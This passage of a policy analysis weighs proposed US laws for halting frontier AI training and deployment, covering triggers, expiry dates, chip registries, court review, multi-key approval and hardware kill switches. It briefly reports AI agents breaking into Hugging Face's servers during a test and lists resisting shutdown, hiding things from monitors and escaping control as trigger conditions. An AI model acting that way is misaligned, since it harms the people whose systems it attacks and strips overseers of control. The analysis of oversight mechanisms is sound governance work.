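Only the FRONTIER Act clearly applies to training. Each order names one developer and its models, so an industry-wide halt would need a separate order for each developer. Officials could serve these orders on the largest companies without a chip registry, but a registry would help them check that a company had not moved the work elsewhere. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and a law that tracked chips inside the United States, the government would have a large part of what a halt requires, though neither law would provide it alone.

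None of the three proposals had become law by the end of November. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted to pass the bill before this Congress ends in January. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is revising it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. She published a summary of the changes on 19 November but had not released the new text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Senate negotiators had not published any text by mid-September. In January, Democrats will take control of the Senate floor from Thune and of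 the Commerce Committee from Cruz.

In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats are too few to end a filibuster or override a veto by the president, who has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN.

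### Written triggers

A written trigger is meant to prevent needless halts by requiring officials to show that a defined condition holds. The two House bills define that condition differently. Under the Kill Switch Act, an AI system must already have caused ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, interfered with a lawful shutdown, concealed something from a monitoring mechanism, or escaped control, and this must have happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The FRONTIER Act's trigger is a danger that has not yet caused harm. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), officials would need to find a foreseeable, material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

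The Kill Switch Act might not cover the kind of event that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. As Broadband Breakfast points out, that attack began inside a test and used an unreleased model, while the bill covers incidents outside testing and systems offered to third parties. Officials could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a test, but they would have to win that argument during an emergency.

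Part of the same trigger is also very broad. The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" covers any case, outside testing, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that includes many ordinary malfunctions. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the Secretary would decide what was proportionate.

A compute threshold leaves less to judgement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* favours one as the main trigger for a pause because officials can measure computation before a model exists, whereas tests of dangerous capabilities cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. The authors expect better algorithms to make any fixed number obsolete, so they suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly, lowering it when a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. These revisions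 would keep the trigger useful but give the panel much of the discretion that a fixed number was supposed to remove.

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trahan's summary describes a power to raise this threshold by rule and none to lower it. That protects small developers from an ambitious regulator. But even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, developers could, a year later, use a third of the computation to train a model as capable as one at the threshold, and the Commerce Secretary would have no power over it. The Kill Switch Act instead requires Homeland Security to update its definitions every year, which could widen or narrow the Act's coverage. Coverage could keep up with the technology, but a company could not tell from the statute whether it would be covered in two years.

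### Expiry dates and who renews them

An expiry date is meant to keep a halt from continuing just because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting it. How well this works depends on who can renew the halt.

The record of American national emergencies is discouraging. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes little more than a published notice. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and presidents were still renewing it 46 years later. Dozens of emergencies are in force, and many provide the legal basis for sanctions. The act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each one, but Congress ignored this requirement for decades.

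Congress originally reserved the right to end an emergency without the president's consent. The Supreme Court ruled such provisions unconstitutional in 1983, so a president can now veto a resolution to end an emergency. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. It first succeeded in 2023, when it ended the COVID-19 emergency about a month before President Biden planned to.

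Expiry dates have worked better when Congress has had to pass a law to keep the power. Nixon's authority over prices and Carter's over credit both ended because Congress did not renew them. Part of the Patriot Act, the 2001 surveillance law, also lapsed in March 2020, because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on how to renew it, not because they judged the power useless. A similar stalemate could end a registry or a justified halt at the wrong time.

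Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could renew a 90-day order any number of times. Each renewal would need a new written finding based on current facts, and a company could challenge it in court, so it would take more work than renewing a national emergency. AI companies would also lobby against each renewal, whereas sanctions mostly target foreigners with little influence in Washington. The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for its orders, so a shutdown would continue until someone acted to end it.

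Repeated renewals also threaten halts that ought to last. With 90-day periods, a warranted halt of ten years would need about 40 renewals. If officials made the right decision 98% of the time, the halt would have only a 45% chance of lasting that long. If officials had a 10% chance of ending a needless halt at each renewal, it would probably end within two years. Expiry dates therefore help a lot if officials can distinguish the two kinds of halt fairly well. If they cannot, shorter periods end both kinds sooner. A legislature could lengthen the period with each renewal, from 90 days to a year and then longer, to catch mistaken halts early while reducing the number of later renewals that a well-founded halt must survive.

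The registry could expire after about five years. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, better algorithms would by then have made it a poor basis for a halt. Congress would have to renew it explicitly to keep it for another purpose, such as catching smugglers, and could debate that purpose openly.

### Limits on who may use the records

Confidentiality rules usually keep records from the public, but the greater risk from a chip registry is that another part of the government will use it. The Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' submissions from federal, state and local public-records laws, and it sets no limit on what Homeland Security, which also runs immigration enforcement, could do with the information. The FRONTIER Act also exempts auditors' reports from public-records requests. These exemptions would protect trade secrets but make it harder for outsiders to notice if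 an agency put the data to a new use.

Legislators can write stricter rules, such as the federal law that forbids the Census Bureau from sharing a person's answers with other agencies, including the IRS and the police. But Congress can suspend such a rule when the protection is most needed. It did so in 1942, when it opened individual census records to other agencies for the duration of the war. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson later found that in 1943 the bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

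It may be safer not to gather records of AI chips in one place. Gun owners' fear of confiscation led Congress to forbid a national gun registry in 1986, yet the police can still trace a gun found at a crime scene. Federal agents ask the manufacturer where it sent the gun, follow the chain to a shop, and ask the shop who bought it. Chipmakers and cloud companies could likewise keep their own records and answer questions about particular chips. Customs officers could then investigate smuggling without anyone having a list of everyone's chips.

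Leaving the records with companies would weaken the cost-lowering effect, though much less than it does for guns. Gun records are spread over tens of thousands of shops, while a government could order a few chipmakers and cloud companies to hand over most of their records within days. A delay of a few days would do little to stop a determined president, and little harm in an emergency. The safeguard would help most against quieter repurposing, because a tax office or trade negotiator would have to ask a company for the records, and the company could object or go to court.

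In *How to not build AGI*, on the website Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes collecting less information to begin with. He suggests that AI chips could enforce limits on computation while reporting only basic operating data, with no access to the models or the data they process. Outsiders could inspect the reporting software to confirm that it recorded nothing else. Officials would then learn less about companies' research, but they would also be less able to tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one of the same size.

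### Courts and published reasons

While the June order kept its models offline, Anthropic called for a transparent process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts. The FRONTIER Act would meet part of that request. A final order would have to state in writing the facts behind it and the conditions for lifting it, and the Commerce Secretary would have to publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and national security. If the Secretary had published methods for assessing the risk, officials would have to apply them first. At a hearing, the company would see the information the Secretary had relied on, and the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

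Few of these protections would apply at first. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment, and without warning the company if the danger seemed too urgent to wait. The order could last up to 45 days, and during that time courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. June's order lasted 18 days, so a similar one under the FRONTIER Act could begin and end without a judge examining its merits. The public might never see it, because only final orders must be published, but Congress would receive a copy within three days.

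Challenges to a final order would go to the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, judges ask whether officials followed the law and gave sensible reasons, and they usually defer to experts on technical questions. Court review is therefore better at stopping repurposing than at correcting an honest mistake about a model. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court had to interpret a statute, which is routine work for judges. A judge who had to decide whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon would probably rely on the government's scientists.

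The Kill Switch Act is harder on companies. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider an order, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could go to the appeals court within 60 days, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Even a company that expected to win in court would therefore probably obey in the meantime.

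The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to block any attempt to get around the procedure. But the clause applies only if that risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. The June letter relied on export controls and foreign military intelligence, and an official who wanted to avoid the new procedure could give those reasons again. The company would then have to prove the government's real reason, possibly without seeing the classified part of the file.

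### Several keys

Another way to prevent misuse is to require more than one person or institution to agree. Neither House bill does this. The Kill Switch Act requires the Homeland Security Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could stop an order. The FRONTIER Act creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would be the government's main expert on these models, but states that the Secretary does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

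Shared control can improve decisions as well as slow them down. Suppose each official independently approves 80% of warranted halts and 20% of needless ones.

| Who must approve | Warranted halts approved | Needless halts approved |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 80% | 20% |
| Both of two | 64% | 4% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 10% |
| All three | 51% | 1% |

Requiring any two of three keyholders to agree does better than relying on one official on both counts, but the gain depends on the keyholders' independence. Three cabinet members who have read the same briefing, and whom the same president can dismiss, may behave like a single official. A cabinet secretary, a panel of judges and a committee of Congress would be more independent, though the Supreme Court's 1983 decision means that Congress could not just give a committee the power to order or veto a halt. Congress could instead make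 any order lapse after, say, 60 days unless both houses pass a law approving it.

Aguirre instead wants legislation to let a judge order a company to stop training or running a system that endangers the public. A court would hear both sides and could not easily trade its order for a concession elsewhere. But a court acts only when someone brings a case with evidence, and the company would usually hold that evidence.

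### Switches that cannot spare a favourite

Officials can still treat companies differently if all the keyholders agree. Both House bills allow selective orders. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model's use by "particular persons or categories of persons", which could include foreigners, as in June. After an incident, the Kill Switch Act could let Homeland Security order a company to suspend accounts that the Secretary had identified as likely to break the law.

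Hardware could make it even easier to apply the controls selectively. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would need valid authorisation to operate, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Aguirre describes a version in which a chip gets permission for a limited amount of training or use and then needs new permission to continue. If the increments are small, withholding the next permission soon stops the work. A government that issued the permissions could also deny them to a particular critic or sell them to a friend.

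Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a "soft pause" in January 2025 that would avoid this. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, would contain a trusted chip that let it run only if it received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them not tied to a military. The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could keep one running without keeping them all running. He presented this as a fallback in case stronger legal liability for AI harms proved insufficient.

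A president who controlled one of the signatures could not have used it to switch off Anthropic's models and spare OpenAI's, or to exempt Nvidia's best customers in return for a share of revenue. But governments could still show favouritism earlier, when deciding which hardware counts as industrial, whether military chips need the mechanism and what happens to the millions of chips that companies installed before it existed.

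Buterin's three keys also work the opposite way from the ones in the table. All three bodies must sign for AI hardware to keep running, so any one of them can stop it by refusing. This makes both warranted and needless pauses easier. If each body's weekly signature had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, through a dispute or a technical fault, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one unintended stop each year. Signatures that lasted a month would reduce this chance, but a real pause would start later. Letting any two of the three bodies keep the hardware running would also reduce it, but a real pause would then need two bodies to refuse.

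The other drawback is that an all-or-nothing switch would stop useful work along with dangerous work. Suppose it raised the cost of a halt from 10 to 30 in the worked example, because hospitals and businesses would lose models they already relied on. The controls would then be worth 2.8 instead of 4.4, so the switch would have to prevent at least 1.6 of expected harm from favouritism and other misuse to be worth having. Officials might also be less willing to order a warranted halt, since it would affect every industry at once.

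### What safeguards cost in the worked example

Suppose that safeguards of all kinds together reduce a wanted halt's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6. The controls are then worth

0.1 × (0.6 − 0.2) × 90 − 1 = 2.6

instead of 4.4. The safeguards cost 1.8, so they have to prevent at least that much harm from needless halts or misuse. If they only prevent needless halts, the required reduction depends on how much a needless halt costs:

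| Expected cost of a needless halt | Reduction in the chance of a needless halt that pays for the safeguards |
|---|---|
| 10 (always ends) | 18 percentage points |
| 28 (one in five becomes permanent) | 7 points |
| 55 (half become permanent) | 4 points |
| 100 (always permanent) | 2 points |

If the chance of a needless halt is close to the 8% suggested by the nuclear record, no safeguard could reduce it by 18 points, so strict safeguards would do more harm than good if needless halts are short. They would be clearly worthwhile if needless halts tended to become permanent. An expiry date that reliably ended needless halts would therefore reduce the need for other safeguards, so it is a better place to start than requiring many people to approve an order.

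Safeguards may also increase a halt's chance of success. Strict limits on the data could persuade some foreign governments that distrust Washington to declare their chips. In the example, regaining 0.2 in the chance of success would offset the entire downside.

### Speed

Critics of strict safeguards worry most about delay. Suppose a dangerous training run takes 100 days, officials learn of the danger on a random day during the run, and they cannot stop a model once it is finished. With a 25-day procedure, a quarter of these models would be finished before officials could act, which alone would cut the controls' chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6.

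A government can avoid most of this by acting first and reviewing later, which is how the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would work. A mistaken 45-day stop would lose a company money and time but do far less damage than a mistaken halt of several years. The Secretary also could not keep a company shut down through successive provisional orders, because a second order against similar work would need materially different facts. The danger is that officials would use short orders to extract concessions. Anthropic, for instance, made commitments to the government when it got its models back. Publishing provisional orders within a few days, with redactions, would make it harder to extract concessions without delaying the orders themselves.

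Reporting an incident can take longer than issuing the order. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. In the 100-day example, a 15-day wait would reduce the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.68 and lower the controls' value by about 1.1, without protecting anyone from misuse. The FRONTIER Act gives the private organisations that audit the largest developers 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk. Shortening these deadlines would save time with less loss of protection against misuse than removing a hearing.

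Some emergencies move too fast for any government order. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI told its staff to pause a suspicious agent's activity unless they could identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios. A cabinet secretary could not read a technical assessment in that time. Government powers are therefore better suited to decisions about training runs, which take weeks or months, and companies have to handle escaping agents themselves. A law can still require companies to have that ability, as the Kill Switch Act would, without giving officials faster powers of their own.

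### Whether one Congress can bind the next

Most of these safeguards would be ordinary laws. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court repeated the long-standing rule that a later Congress can repeal a statute or make exceptions to it. The FRONTIER Act tries to make exceptions harder. It would bar courts from reading any other law as allowing the government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly referred to the act's procedure.

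A similar clause failed before. In 1978, after revelations of illegal wiretapping, Congress made the procedures in its new surveillance law the "exclusive means" of wiretapping for foreign intelligence. From October 2001 the Bush administration intercepted some international calls without following those procedures. When newspapers revealed this in 2005, the Justice Department argued that Congress's 2001 authorisation of force against al-Qaeda had implicitly permitted it. In 2008 Congress rewrote the clause so that only an express authorisation would count. The FRONTIER Act's wording already rules out such implied permission, but enforcing it would still depend on someone discovering the breach and a court ruling against the president.

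A treaty would be somewhat harder to abandon. Congress can override a treaty in American law, but other countries would notice and might stop accepting inspections or limits on their own AI companies. The same difficulty would protect a warranted halt from a president who wanted to trade it away, but it would also make a needless halt harder to end, since several governments might have to agree to lift it.

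Technical limits may last longer than legal ones. If chips report their location but cannot be shut down remotely, a later government could add remote shutdown to chips already in use only if the manufacturer could install it through a software update. Control over software updates could therefore matter more than the statute. An update could also defeat an all-or-nothing switch by making some chips ignore a missing signature. To make either limit last, a legislature would have to decide who may sign updates and ensure that no single government or company can do so alone.
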